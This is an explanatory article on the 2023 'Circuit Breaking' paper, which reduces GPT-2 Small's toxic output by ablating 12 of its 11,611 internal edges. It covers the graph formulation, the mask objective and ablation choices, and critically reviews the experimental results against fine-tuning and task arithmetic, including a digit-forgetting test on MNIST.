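# "Circuit Breaking" (2023): removing a language model's behaviour by cutting a few internal connections

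## The paper and the ideas it builds on

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) proposed weakening an unwanted behaviour in a language model by finding the few internal connections responsible for it and permanently cutting them. In their main experiment, they cut 12 of the 11,611 connections in GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The edited model produced less toxic text, such as abuse and slurs, with little damage to its performance on other inputs.

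Maximilian Li, Xander Davies and Max Nadeau, then at Harvard, presented the paper as a poster on 28 July 2023 at *Challenges in Deployable Generative AI*, a one-day workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They posted it to the preprint server arXiv that September and revised it in January 2024. The paper is short because the workshop limited submissions to four pages, with a fifth for the final version (ICML, *Challenges of Deploying Generative AI*, 2023). Reviewers could skip the appendices, which contain a good part of the substance, including the account of how to write a model as a graph, a second experiment and the authors' list of limitations.

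### Why pretraining rewards toxic text

A model like GPT-2 takes in a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that in fact came next gets a high probability. The measure of failure is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

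$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. A token that got a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token that got one in a hundred adds 4.61. Lower is better.

The formula does not distinguish text that people would want from text they would not. The web contains a lot of abuse, so a model that predicts abuse well has a lower loss on web text than one that predicts it badly. Such a model can also write abuse, because it writes by drawing one token after another from its own predictions. More generally, Li and colleagues write that some behaviours improve performance on the pretraining objective but harm it on the tasks people later use the model for.

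Developers usually deal with this by fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples or on human ratings. Li and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is poor at removing what a model learned in pretraining. They also distinguished their problem from machine unlearning, which aims to turn a model into the one that training would have produced without certain examples. That requires a list of the examples, and nobody can list every toxic passage in a training set scraped from the web. Li and colleagues needed only a small set of inputs on which the model behaves badly.

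### GPT-2 Small as a graph

GPT-2 Small is a transformer with 12 layers, each made up of 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes how much weight to put on every token up to that point, then copies information from the tokens with the most weight. An MLP block is a small, ordinary neural network that processes each position separately.

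Heads and MLP blocks do not pass their results along a chain. They all share a running sum, the residual stream, which holds one long vector of numbers for each position. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write it out for the attention layers. The stream starts as $x_0$, which encodes the tokens and their positions. If $x_i$ is the stream when it reaches attention layer $i$, and $h_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th head of that layer, then the layer changes the stream to

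$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

The MLP block then adds its own output in the same way, and after the last layer the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because components only ever add to the stream, the input to any component is a plain sum, with one term for the original text and one for each earlier component. (The model rescales the sum before each component uses it, which does not change the point.)

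This makes it natural to treat the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the input, the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node whose input includes its output, even when the two are many layers apart. This gives 11,611 edges. A head in the first layer has one incoming edge, from the input. Each layer adds 13 nodes, so a head in the second layer has 14 incoming edges, a head in the third has 27, and a head in the last has 144. In total, the heads have 10,440 incoming edges, the MLP blocks have 1,014 and the output has 157.

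A model has no single correct graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in the same GPT-2 Small, roughly the number that results from giving each head separate inputs for queries, keys and values. Queries and keys together determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies. Li and colleagues used the coarser graph and listed the finer one as one way to make their cuts more precise.

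### Circuits

A circuit is a part of the graph that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, which proposed that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a neural network by studying the connections between its neurons. In later work on language models, the nodes are often whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which are coarser than neurons but easier to work with.

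The best-known example in GPT-2 Small is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads that together detect the name that occurs twice, suppress it, and copy the remaining name to the output.

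They found these heads with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the signal along one route, such as from one head straight to the output, with the signal that head produces on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the route mattered. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to any set of routes through any computational graph, so researchers can specify which routes they think a behaviour depends on and measure how much of the behaviour those routes account for.

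All this took a lot of manual work, part of which Conmy and colleagues automated. Their algorithm, ACDC, goes through the graph from output to input, disables one edge at a time, and removes the edge permanently if the model's predictions on the task barely change. The remaining edges form the circuit. On a task about years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should exceed 17), ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Later methods need much less computation. Edge attribution patching, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it, estimates the importance of the edges from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass.

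Li and colleagues adopted the graph and the idea of disabling edges, but they wanted to remove a behaviour rather than explain it. ACDC discards the edges a behaviour doesn't need, whereas they wanted to find the few it depends on, so that they could remove those and leave the rest of the model running.

### Ablating a node and ablating an edge

Disabling part of a model in this way is called ablation. It means replacing a signal inside the model with a value that carries no information about the current input. The signal can be everything a node sends out, or only what it sends to one particular destination.

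A toy network that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use as their running example makes the difference easy to see. It has two components, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream:

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The output of $f_0$ occurs twice, once as a direct contribution to $y$ and once as part of the input to $f_1$. Ablating the node $f_0$ replaces both occurrences with a constant $c$:

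$$y = x + c + f_1(x + c).$$

Ablating only the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ replaces the second and leaves the first alone:

$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1(x + c).$$

Now suppose that $f_0$ contributes something useful directly to the output, and also sends $f_1$ a signal that $f_1$ turns into abuse. Ablating the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ stops the abuse but keeps the useful contribution, which ablating the node $f_0$ would remove.

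*Circuit Breaking* cuts edges because one component may serve several purposes, an observation it cites from *Zoom In*. If so, cutting one of the component's outgoing connections spares the others. The indirect-object circuit offers some support. It includes induction heads, which researchers already knew could continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in the text. In the indirect-object task, these heads help to signal that a name has occurred twice. Ablating one of them to stop the model from repeating itself would probably damage its handling of names as well.

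In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 145 outgoing edges, and ablating the head as a node amounts to cutting all of them. Node ablation is in this sense a special case of edge ablation, which can also cut some of a head's edges and leave the rest. But edge ablation requires a search over 11,611 edges, compared with only 156 heads and MLP blocks. It also protects other behaviours only partially. If two behaviours depend on the same signal from the same head to the same destination, cutting that edge harms both.

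The remaining choice is the constant $c$. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which is often not neutral. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for that reason. Li and colleagues similarly argued that zero can act as a strong signal where it is a very unusual value. Mean ablation sets $c$ to the signal's average over the training data. Li and colleagues thought that this better captures a lack of information, since the average is the best general guess at an unseen value. They used both methods in their experiments.

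Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research argued in 2022 that zero ablation and mean ablation both push a model into internal states that no real input would produce. They preferred to substitute the signal from another real input. Li and colleagues acknowledged this objection in their limitations. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (2024), Li and the statistician Lucas Janson choose the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss, so that any remaining damage comes from the missing information and as little as possible from an odd replacement value. The choice of replacement affects how to interpret any ablation result, because a behaviour can weaken either when the model loses information it needs or when the replacement disrupts later computation.

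### "Circuit breakers" are a different method

A better-known paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), has a similar name but uses a different method. Instead of cutting edges, they train a small set of additional weights so that the model's internal representations point away from their original direction on harmful text but stay close to the original on ordinary text. If the model starts a harmful answer, the changed representations no longer support the rest of it. They cite Li and colleagues as an earlier attempt to eliminate harmful circuits from the bottom up, and write that such methods "have proven insufficient". They don't test this claim directly, and their main comparisons are with refusal training, adversarial training and classifiers applied to the model's internal states. They thank Davies, among others, for feedback.

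## How the method chooses which connections to cut

### What counts as removing a behaviour

Li and colleagues treat a behaviour as a collection of texts that the model predicts well. Formally, it is a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over texts on which the model's loss is below some cutoff $K$. To tell behaviours apart, they use the total variation distance,

$$\delta(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|\mathcal{D}(x)-\mathcal{D}'(x)\right|,$$

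which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text has a positive probability under both. At 1, the behaviours are completely disjoint.

Their Definition 3.1 then sets the task. Write $\mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{D})$ for the loss of model $M$ on $\mathcal{D}$. Given $M$ and as many training samples as needed, produce an edited model $M^*$ such that

$$\mathcal{L}(M^*,\mathcal{D}) > K \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{L}(M^*,\mathcal{D}') \le \mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{D}') \text{ for every behaviour } \mathcal{D}' \text{ with } \delta(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}')=1.$$

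The first condition is efficacy and the second is specificity.

The second condition is almost impossible to meet if read literally. A distribution can put all its probability on one text, so any single text with a loss below $K$ counts as a behaviour. An edit would therefore fail if it made even one such text, for example a recipe, slightly harder to predict. In practice, Li and colleagues measure averages over many texts, so the definition serves more as a goal than as a test that an edit could pass.

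It also depends heavily on which texts $\mathcal{D}$ gives any probability. For example, a news report might quote a racist insult to condemn it. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives the report any probability, no disjoint behaviour can include it, and the edited model may become arbitrarily bad at predicting it. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives it none, the edited model has to predict the whole report, including the insult, at least as well as before, while predicting the same insult badly in a forum post. When the insult begins, the model may have only a few earlier words to distinguish the report from the post.

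The distance does not help here because it measures whether two sets of texts overlap, not how similar the texts are. By this measure, two passages that differ by a comma are as far apart as a slur and a recipe. But a network probably processes similar passages with many of the same components, so the texts that an edit is most likely to damage are among those the definition protects most strictly.

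### From a running sum to 11,611 edges

The search for an edit starts from the graph of GPT-2, which Li and colleagues obtain by what they call a residual rewrite. They write out, term by term, the sum that each component reads:

$$S^A_i = I + \sum_{i'<i}\Big(M_{i'} + \sum_{j} A_{i',j}\Big), \qquad S^M_i = S^A_i + \sum_j A_{i,j}.$$

Here $I$ is the embedded input text, $A_{i,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $i$, and $M_i$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. $S^A_i$ is the input to each head in layer $i$. $S^M_i$ is the input to the MLP block, and it also includes the outputs of the heads in the same layer. Ablating an edge replaces one term in one of these sums.

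Counting pairs of nodes confirms the total of 11,611 edges. The 158 nodes form $158 \times 157 / 2 = 12{,}403$ pairs, and every pair has an edge except the $12 \times 66 = 792$ pairs of heads in the same layer.

There are about $10^{40}$ ways to choose 12 of these edges, too many to try, and the right number to cut isn't known in advance. Ranking the edges by the effect of ablating each one alone is feasible but unreliable, because the effect of ablating several together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Li and colleagues therefore learn which edges to cut by gradient descent, the same procedure used to train networks.

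### Cutting one edge

Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change by small amounts, and an edge is either there or not. So each edge $e$ from node $A$ to node $B$ gets a mask weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1, and $B$ receives the blend

$$w_e\, v_A + (1-w_e)\,\mu_A,$$

where $v_A$ is the real output of $A$ and $\mu_A$ is the replacement value, either zero or the mean.

Suppose a node receives three signals, $2.0$, $0.5$ and $-0.3$, which add up to $2.2$. Real signals are long vectors, but the arithmetic is the same for each entry. Zero ablation of the edge that carries the $0.5$ replaces that signal with 0, so the node receives $2.0 + 0 - 0.3 = 1.7$. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average. If the average is $0.4$, the node receives $2.1$. With mean ablation and a mask weight of $0.25$, the blend is $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.425$, and the node receives $2.125$.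 Every other node that receives the same signal still gets $0.5$.

In this example, zero ablation moves the input by 0.5 and mean ablation by 0.1. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out another difference in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Mean ablation deletes only what varies from one input to another, while zero ablation also deletes what is constant. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. The edge looks dispensable if its signal is replaced with the one from another text, because nothing changes, but it looks essential if the signal is replaced with zero, because that destroys the position information. A mask learned with zeros and a mask learned with means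 may therefore pick out different edges even when both work.

### What the mask is trained to do

All mask weights start at 1, which is the original model. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W, D_{\text{train}}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(W, D_{\text{behaviour}}) + \lambda(t)\,R(W),$$

where $W$ is the whole set of mask weights. The first term is the loss on ordinary text, for which Li and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web text. The second is the loss on a small set of bad examples, with a minus sign, so that a higher loss there counts as an improvement. The third is a penalty meant to keep the number of ablated edges small.

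An edit that raises the loss on toxic text by 1 is worth making only if it raises the loss on ordinary text by less than $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ was 0.2 for the zero-ablation mask and 0.15 for the mean-ablation mask.

This objective only loosely approximates Definition 3.1. It omits the cutoff $K$, so the second term keeps favouring a higher loss on the bad examples however high the loss already is. It also replaces the guarantee for every disjoint behaviour with an average over web text, where small gains elsewhere can offset serious damage to the model's performance on a rare kind of writing. The web text also contains some abuse, which the first term favours preserving.

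The factor $\lambda(t)$ is the penalty for each ablated edge, and it rises during training. Li and colleagues found that with a rising penalty, training first finds a set of ablations that works and then a smaller one. For GPT-2 they set $\lambda(t) = (t-20)/10000$. At $t = 120$ the penalty is 0.01, so with $\alpha = 0.2$, an ablation that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged must raise the loss on toxic text by at least 0.05 to offset the penalty.

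That reading assumes that $R$ counts ablated edges, but the paper's formula for GPT-2 is $R = \sum_e w_e$, the sum of the weights, where 1 means that an edge is intact. Minimising that sum with a positive $\lambda$ would favour ablating as many edges as possible without raising the two losses too much, so 12 ablations out of 11,611 would be a strange result. According to a footnote, the penalty applies to large sets of ablated edges. The appendix, on a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, uses $\sum_e \sqrt{1-w_e}$, which does penalise ablation. The schedule also fits this version. With $\lambda$ slightly negative before $t = 20$, it would encourage ablations at first and discourage them afterwards, as Li and colleagues describe. Most likely the GPT-2 formula should have $1 - w_e$ in place of $w_e$, or the code measured the weights in the opposite direction.

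The square root in the digit experiment's penalty pushes weights towards the ends of their range. Half-cutting two edges gives a penalty of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$, whereas cutting one edge completely gives a penalty of 1. A plain sum would give 1 in both cases, so it would not push weights towards the ends.

Some push is useful because each edge must end up either fully cut or fully intact. After training, Li and colleagues ablate every edge whose weight is at or below a threshold $\tau$ and restore all the others. They report $\tau = 0.5$ for the digits and no value for GPT-2. This rounding can change the model a good deal if many weights end up in the middle. With $\tau = 0.5$, an edge at 0.45 loses the rest of its signal, while an edge at 0.55 gets all of it back. The GPT-2 masks ablated 12 edges with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation. The larger number is a little surprising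 because mean ablation used a lower $\alpha$, which should favour fewer cuts. One possible explanation is that a zero usually disturbs the receiving node more than a mean does, so fewer zeros are needed for the same effect.

Once the mask is fixed, the chosen edges stay ablated on every input, toxic or not.

### Two claimed advantages over fine-tuning

As a baseline, Li and colleagues minimised the same first two terms by fine-tuning all of GPT-2's weights. They give two reasons to prefer the mask.

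The first is that fine-tuning has too much freedom. The objective is contradictory because it rewards a low loss on all web text, including the abuse in it, and a high loss on the listed examples of abuse. A model with more than 100 million adjustable weights can satisfy both by memorising the list. It then does badly on those passages but stays fluent in every other kind of abuse. A mask that cuts 12 of 11,611 edges can't memorise the list, because the choice of edges holds only about 133 bits, enough to store some 17 characters of plain text. Any effect on the listed examples therefore has to come from pathways that toxic text in general uses.

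The argument is sound but limited. If the model has no pathways that specialise in toxic text, a mask cannot separate toxic text from other text, while fine-tuning could still build that distinction. Memorisation also wasn't much of a problem for the fine-tuned baseline. With early stopping (ending the training when results on a separate set of examples get worse), its high loss carried over to toxic text that it had not seen.

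The second reason is that ablation preserves the model's structure. Even light fine-tuning can reorganise how a model computes its answers, which may invalidate what researchers had already learned about it. Ablation changes no weights, and restoring the edges undoes it. Li and colleagues also argue that ablation is unlikely to change how the model reasons or add to its knowledge, because it "strictly decreases the amount of information" available to the computation.

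### Does cutting an edge only take information away?

A replacement value that is the same for every input carries no information about the input, but it can still cause errors in later components. Li and Janson separate two effects of replacing a signal. Deletion is the loss of the information the signal carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of a value that later components process as a real signal. Those components may then respond as if the text were different, or combine the false value with true ones into a state that never arose in training.

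Their example has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and one component that the model relies on to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the component's output is instead replaced with the signal that normally accompanies the second input, the model has just as little information about its input, but on the first input it puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

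To measure how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson compared replacement values on the indirect-object task. They ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time and recorded how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. Besides zero and the mean, they used the optimal constant,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M_A(X,a)$ is the model's prediction on input $X$ with the output of component $A$ set to $a$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

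For the median component, the loss from the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. All three delete the same information, so the difference is due to spoofing, which on that task accounted for roughly nine tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Even the optimal constant may cause a little spoofing, since a component that always sends a strong, exact signal may have no neutral value.

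These percentages don't transfer directly to *Circuit Breaking*, which ablates edges instead of whole components and selects them partly for doing little harm to ordinary text. They still weaken the argument from information. The training objective favours any ablation that raises the loss on toxic text, whether by removing a signal or by introducing a false one. Some of the 12 zeros may work by giving a false signal to the components that receive them.

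There is better evidence for the narrower claim that ablation is unlikely to give a model new abilities. Li and Janson worried that a trained constant might act like fine-tuning and make unrelated components produce a behaviour. To check, they kept random sets of 400 to 500 edges, ablated everything else and trained the constants briefly. On the indirect-object task, these random circuits had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit chosen by their search.

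### Masks that settle at 0 or 1

That search was also a response to the rounding problem. Li and Janson note that when a mask is trained directly, as in *Circuit Breaking*, its weights tend to get stuck at intermediate values. Gradient descent finds the best strength for each signal, which is often somewhere between zero and full strength.

An alternative, uniform gradient sampling, learns a probability $p_e$ that edge $e$ should stay. For each training input, it draws a new mask weight for every edge, where 1 keeps the edge fully and 0 ablates it fully. With probability $q = p_e(1-p_e)$, the weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 with probability $p_e - q/2$ and 0 with probability $1 - p_e - q/2$. For example, an edge with $p_e = 0.8$ is fully kept 72% of the time, fully ablated 12% of the time and partly ablated 16% of the time.

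Only the partly ablated draws are used to estimate how the edge affects the loss. If $f(w)$ is the loss when the edge has weight $w$ and everything else stays fixed, then the average slope over evenly spread weights is

$$\int_0^1 f'(w)\,dw = f(1) - f(0),$$

which is the difference between keeping the edge and cutting it. A directly trained mask follows the slope at its current weight, which may point towards 0.6. The average slope compares the two ends, so an edge's probability moves towards whichever end is better. The method does this for many edges at once and assumes that they don't interfere with each other much. As $p_e$ nears 0 or 1, partial draws become rare. Li and Janson found that all but a handful of edges ended near one extreme, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

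They used the method to find which edges to keep in the finer graph of GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges. For the task of identifying indirect objects, it found a circuit of 385 edges. This is 52% smaller than the smallest circuit of similar accuracy found by ACDC, the edge-by-edge search of Conmy and colleagues.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, independently tested both ideas. Its main score measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour on a task, with zero being perfect. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits score 0.75. Uniform gradient sampling scored 0.03, the same as the best method overall, a refinement of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, a model of half a billion parameters, uniform gradient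 sampling scored 0.20 and the refinement scored 0.08. Uniform gradient sampling also needed too much memory to run on the benchmark's two larger models, which have 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Optimal constants did less well. With ordinary edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, they scored 0.30 and means scored 0.29, while signals taken from a matched input with different names scored 0.03 (lower is better). The comparison is somewhat unfair to optimal constants because Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with matched inputs, which favours circuits found the same way. To save computation, they also learned the constants separately, whereas Li and Janson recommend learning them together with the mask. The benchmark scores circuits by how well they preserve a behaviour, so it does not test whether either idea would find better edges to cut when the aim is to remove a behaviour.

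## What the experiments found

Li and colleagues tested their method mainly on GPT-2 Small, where the behaviour to remove was generating toxic text. An appendix covers a second test, on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For the main experiment, they took ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and toxic text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" message board. They kept only the 4chan posts that scored above 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, a toxicity-rating service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which researchers won't be able to score new posts in the same way.

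### Measures and baselines

"Circuit Breaking" measures efficacy by the edited model's loss on toxic text it did not see in training, which should go up, and by the toxicity of what it writes after a toxic prompt, which should go down. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scores the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. The paper also measures loss on only the passages where the original model's loss was below 5, and toxicity on only the prompts where the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

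To test specificity, Li and colleagues measured the model's loss on unseen web text, which they call "incoherence". They also measured it on web text that followed a toxic passage, because an edit aimed at toxic text could easily damage the model's ability to write sensibly after reading some.

They compared their two masks with three ways of changing the model's weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the toxic examples and does nothing to protect other text. Joint fine-tuning adds that protection, using the same two loss terms as the mask, with $\alpha = 0.2$. Task arithmetic comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and starts by making the model worse on purpose. If $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ is the set after fine-tuning on toxic text, the edited weights are

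$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how far to move in the opposite direction.

| Measure | Original | Gradient ascent | Task arithmetic | Joint fine-tuning | 12 edges, zero ablation | 84 edges, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on toxic text | 4.954 | 21.339 | 5.357 | 11.817 | 5.027 | 4.895 |
| Loss on toxic text (original below 5) | 4.435 | 20.980 | 4.827 | 13.020 | 4.486 | 4.470 |
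| Toxicity of completions | 0.453 | 0.015 | 0.351 | 0.009 | 0.328 | 0.280 |
| Toxicity of completions (original above 0.9) | 0.944 | 0.013 | 0.631 | 0.008 | 0.567 | 0.441 |
| Loss on web text | 4.264 | 15.287 | 4.427 | 4.240 | 4.280 | 4.180 |
| Loss on web text after a toxic passage | 4.617 | 18.415 | 4.731 | 7.402 | 4.623 | 4.515 |

Gradient ascent left the model unable to predict text. Its loss on web text was 15.287, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability. Its completions scored only 0.015 for toxicity on Detoxify, presumably because they were gibberish, so a low score is a good result only if the model can still write coherently.

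Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated toxic completions and slightly lowered the loss on web text. But when the web text followed a toxic passage, fine-tuning increased the loss from 4.617 to 7.402, equivalent to a rise in perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) from about 101 to about 1,640. The model seems to have learned to predict badly whenever the text so far is toxic, which means many of its harmless completions may be nonsense.

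The 12-edge cut had a smaller effect on toxicity and did far less damage. It reduced average toxicity by 28%, from 0.453 to 0.328, and the loss after a toxic passage barely changed. The 84-edge cut reduced toxicity by 38% and improved the model's predictions of web text, an improvement that the first term of the training objective rewards.

The web-text losses are high for GPT-2 Small. A loss of 4.264 is a perplexity of 71. Ilharco and colleagues measured 25.2 for the same model on Wikipedia articles, giving it up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The texts differ, but the gap suggests that Li and colleagues used short passages. If so, their test would miss damage that appears only in longer passages.

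### Milder completions without a higher loss

Under Definition 3.1, an edit removes toxic behaviour only if it raises the loss on toxic text above a cutoff $K$. Li and colleagues give no value of $K$ for GPT-2, but the natural choice is 5, the figure they used to filter the toxic passages. On the filtered passages, cutting 12 edges raised the loss from 4.435 to 4.486, and cutting 84 edges raised it to 4.470, both well below 5. On toxic text as a whole, the 84-edge cut lowered the loss from 4.954 to 4.895, so the edited model predicted that text slightly better than the original did. Both cuts made completions milder, but neither removed the behaviour as the paper defines it.

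The 12-edge cut doesn't even improve on the original by the two loss terms it was meant to balance. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the table gives

$$4.264 - 0.2 \times 4.954 = 3.273 \quad\text{for the original, and}\quad 4.280 - 0.2 \times 5.027 = 3.275$$

for the edited model, where lower is better. The cut may have done better on the text used for training, but on new text the gain and the cost cancel out. For the 84-edge cut, with $\alpha = 0.15$, the same sum improves from 3.521 to 3.446, and all of the improvement comes from web text.

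One possible reason the completions changed so much more than the loss is that the loss is an average over all the tokens in a passage, and most of the words in an abusive post are ordinary. Suppose that one token in 30 is a slur, and that an edit makes each slur ten times less likely. Each slur then adds $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the sum, which raises the average by only 0.077, about as much as the 12-edge cut raised it. A small general improvement in predicting ordinary words could cancel this increase completely, as may have happened with 84 edges. Li and colleagues didn't break the loss down by token, so we can't confirm this explanation from the table. If it is right, average loss is a poor measure of how well an edit removes a behaviour that depends on a few words, and the completion scores are more informative.

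### The comparison with task arithmetic

The 12-edge cut did better than task arithmetic in four of the table's six rows, with less toxic completions and less damage to performance on web text. Task arithmetic did better in the other two, which are the rows closest to Definition 3.1. It raised the loss on toxic text to 5.357, compared with 5.027 for the cut, and on the filtered passages to 4.827, compared with 4.486. These two results contradict the paper's claim that the cut beats task arithmetic on every measure of efficacy and specificity.

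The result also depends on $\lambda$, whose value Li and colleagues don't report. Ilharco and colleagues used the largest value that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. In the *Circuit Breaking* table, task arithmetic raised perplexity on web text from about 71 to about 84, so it was probably applied much more strongly than that rule would allow. A smaller $\lambda$ would have raised perplexity less, but it would probably have left the completions more toxic. The cut already had lower perplexity and less toxic completions than task arithmetic, so better tuning would probably not reverse the result for completions.

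GPT-2 Small is also an unfavourable model for task arithmetic. In Ilharco and colleagues' own tests, the method reduced the share of toxic completions from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small and from 4.8% to 0.8% in GPT-2 Large. But using a larger model may not be enough. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that the plain method failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B, which is more than 50 times as large as GPT-2 Small.

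I would put more weight on the lack of tuning for joint fine-tuning, where the edited model had toxicity to spare.

The gradient-ascent model's completions had a toxicity score of 0.009, far below what either cut achieved. A weaker version might have been more toxic than this but still less toxic than the cut models, and could have done less damage after toxic passages. Li and colleagues report only one setting. In image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that moving only part of the way from the original weights to the gradient-ascent weights avoided most of the damage and gave a better trade-off than subtracting a task vector. Li and colleagues list stronger baselines among the ways to improve their study.

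### The worst prompts and the missing controls

The largest improvements in the table are on the worst prompts, those whose completions scored above 0.9. Their average toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567 with 12 edges cut and to 0.441 with 84. Part of this drop may be regression to the mean. Language models usually sample tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to a toxic completion on one run and a harmless one on the next. Choosing prompts by their high scores therefore partly selects for unusually toxic runs. If the original model ran on those prompts again, its average would probably fall below 0.944 without any edit.

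Li and colleagues report neither a second run nor how they generated the completions. If they always took the most probable token, there was no luck in the draw, but even a trivial change to the model could still have tipped some of these completions onto a milder path. The averages over all prompts avoid the problem, so the fall from 0.453 to 0.328 is the better estimate of what the 12-edge cut did. (The paper's text gives the starting value as 0.458.)

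The paper also has no repeated runs or error bars and doesn't give the number of prompts, so the gap between the 12-edge cut (0.328) and task arithmetic (0.351) could be due to chance. All the toxicity results come from one small model and one automatic classifier, with no human ratings.

*Circuit Breaking* also doesn't compare cutting these 12 edges with cutting randomly chosen ones, which would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of edges. Ilharco and colleagues ran a check of this kind on GPT-2 Small. Changing the weights by the same amount in a random direction reduced toxic completions from 3.7% to 3.2%, while the task vector reduced them to 2.5%. With 1,000 completions per model, the random change made a difference of only five completions, which could easily be noise, but so could much of the difference between the random change and the task vector. *Head Pursuit* (2025)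 had a clearer result with Mistral, a larger model. Flipping the sign of selected attention heads' outputs made its text less toxic, while doing the same to random heads left toxicity unchanged or raised it.

Most of GPT-2's 11,611 edges probably matter very little, so 12 drawn from all of them would be a weak control. A stronger control would draw from edges that have a large effect on the model, as *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did for a different behaviour.

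### Forgetting a digit

The second experiment has a much clearer measure of success. Li and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then tried to stop it from recognising one digit, such as 3. The graph has a node for every pixel, hidden neuron and output, so each edge is a single weight.

Li and colleagues grouped the digits into five arbitrary pairs and gave each pair one output. With a separate output for each digit, the task would be trivial, because the mask could cut every connection into the output for 3. If 3 shares an output with 7, for example, the network still needs that output to recognise 7s. The mask therefore has to cut the connections that lead from the shape of a 3 to the shared output and leave those for a 7 intact.

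Using 30 examples of the digit 3, Li and colleagues found a mask that cut 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly 100% to 21%, close to the 20% that random guessing would give. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. They call this "a modest success".

The effect on new 3s is good evidence that the mask did not just memorise the 30 examples. Memorisation was a greater risk here than with GPT-2, because a choice of 400 edges from 38,000 can encode about 3,200 bits, compared with 133 for the 12-edge mask. The damage to the other digits is harder to judge, because their error rate rose from 1% to 3% but the paper doesn't break the errors down by digit. If all the extra errors fell on the digit paired with 3, which the pairing was supposed to protect, accuracy on that digit would have dropped by about 18 percentage points.

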